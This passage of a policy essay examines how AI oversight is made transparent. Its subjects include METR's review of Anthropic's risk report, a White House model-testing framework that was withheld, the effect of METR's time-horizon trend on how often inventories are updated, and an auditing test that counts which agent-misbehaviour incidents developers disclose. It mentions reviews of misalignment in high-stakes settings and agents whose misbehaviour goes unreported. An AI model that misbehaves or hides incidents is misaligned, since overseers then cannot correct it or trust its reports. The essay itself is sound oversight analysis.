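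That is a better reason for secrecy than most agencies gave, since publishing the details could make the risk worse. But it leaves the public in a similar position. Brinsa quotes METR admitting that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR at least published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Britain does not even publish the number of transparency records departments have withheld.

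The terms of access also vary. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed anything in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review of another part of the August report. Anthropic used neither power, and METR expected different terms in future. An auditor who needs the subject's permission to publish is still in a weak position. When the Government Accountability Office examined the tax agency, it had a legal right to records and could report which tools were missing from the list. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would give legislators access that does not depend on the company's goodwill.

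Government testers could fill this gap if they were independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had recently asked officials at the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report to it informally. This raised concerns about their independence. If the White House can influence assessments, developers might avoid candid criticism or face politically motivated criticism.

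### A framework that nobody outside can check

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page text titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI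 Framework Records*, 2026). It cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal or privileged communications.

Some secrecy is reasonable here, since a detailed test for cyberattack skills could help an attacker. But the group had also asked which legal powers the framework relies on and who the government's "trusted partners" are, and much of that could probably be public without helping attackers. New York officials made a similar mistake when they used good reasons for hiding source code to justify not naming their systems.

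The secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the government follows through. The Stanford researchers who checked the first federal AI orders could not verify whether most of the requirements had been met, but they knew what officials had promised. With the new framework, outsiders cannot tell which models count as "covered", what testers must do, or what happens if a model does badly. The government may be testing models thoroughly, but there is no public evidence either way.

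Other cases offer slightly more evidence. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review after the Medicare breach and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Within days of METR's assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met its threshold, whereas US agencies took far longer to act on the 2023 audit of their inventories. But announcing that a threshold has been met is much easier than correcting hundreds of inventory entries, and the announcement alone does not show what precautions followed.

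### Annual lists and fast-changing models

METR measures AI progress partly through time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. An annual inventory leaves time for more than three doublings:

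12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.33 doublings

2^3.33 ≈ 10

At that rate, if the best model can do a 27-hour task when an agency publishes its list, the best model can do a 270-hour task when the next list comes out. That is nearly seven working weeks. The same calculation works for other intervals:

| Time between reports | Growth in task length |
|---|---:|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
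| 1 year | 10 times |
| 2 years | 100 times |

Canada planned to review its rules on automated decisions every two years. The EU's registration duty begins in December 2027, about one year from now.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. A 10% change in either direction from 3.6 months would give annual growth of between 8 and 13 times. The check did not test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

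The larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figures and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If AI's performance on real work grows at that slower rate, a yearly list will go out of date more slowly than the tenfold figure suggests.

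Tenfold growth in task length does not make AI ten times as dangerous, and a rule-based system for pension claims does not change when a laboratory releases a better model. The calculation matters most for entries that name a product but not the model inside it. New York's inventory, for example, lists ChatGPT for drafting emails. OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT several times in a year, and the entry will still be correct, but any safety test the city did on the old model may no longer apply.

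More frequent lists would help, but agencies that struggled to produce one list a year are unlikely to produce four good ones. It would be more practical to require a new entry after important events such as a change of model, new permissions or a serious incident. Canada already requires a new assessment when a department significantly changes a system. For developers, the useful trigger would be the day a new model becomes available to most of the company's staff, because a rule tied to public release would miss models the company is already using to build their successors.

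### How well supported each prediction is

| Prediction | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked reports by developers will omit or underrate some serious problems | Strong | Outside checks of agency inventories usually found this, and it has already happened at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Reviewers with good access will find mistakes | Strong | The Dutch auditors, the Government Accountability Office and METR all did |
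| Listing frontier models will be easier than listing what people do with them | Fairly strong | There are few developers and a vast number of users, though nobody has completed either list |
| Compulsory rules will make developers disclose more | Moderate | Britain's rule worked for tools that departments already knew about, but companies have different incentives |
| Oversight of frontier AI will be worse overall than the agency inventories | A guess | Nobody has measured the two in the same way |
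| Task lengths will keep growing tenfold each year | A guess | The trend could speed up, slow down or matter less outside benchmarks |

The three views are partly compatible. A few companies can be easier to watch than hundreds of agencies and still need outside checks. But the views predict different results for one measurement a government could make. An auditor with legal access to a developer's records would search them for serious incidents, then count how many the company had disclosed before anyone forced it to.

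Suppose the auditor finds 40 incidents, of which the company had disclosed 10, or 25%. If the pessimists are right, that share will stay low even after reporting becomes mandatory. If rules and repetition work, the share will start low and rise over several years, especially at companies that auditors visit. If a few developers are easy to watch, the share should already be high, perhaps 80% or 90%, before any new law takes effect.

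The auditor would have to search the raw logs of what agents did, because a company's incident list leaves out anything the company never noticed. The number of disclosed incidents would not be enough by itself, because if OpenAI reported twice as many next year, its agents might have misbehaved more often, or its staff might have become better at finding and admitting problems.

The EU's database will allow an easier test from December 2027, at least for companies that sell AI for sensitive purposes. Researchers could compile their own list of hiring software on sale in Europe, then check how much of it is in the database and how many providers have declared their products not high-risk.
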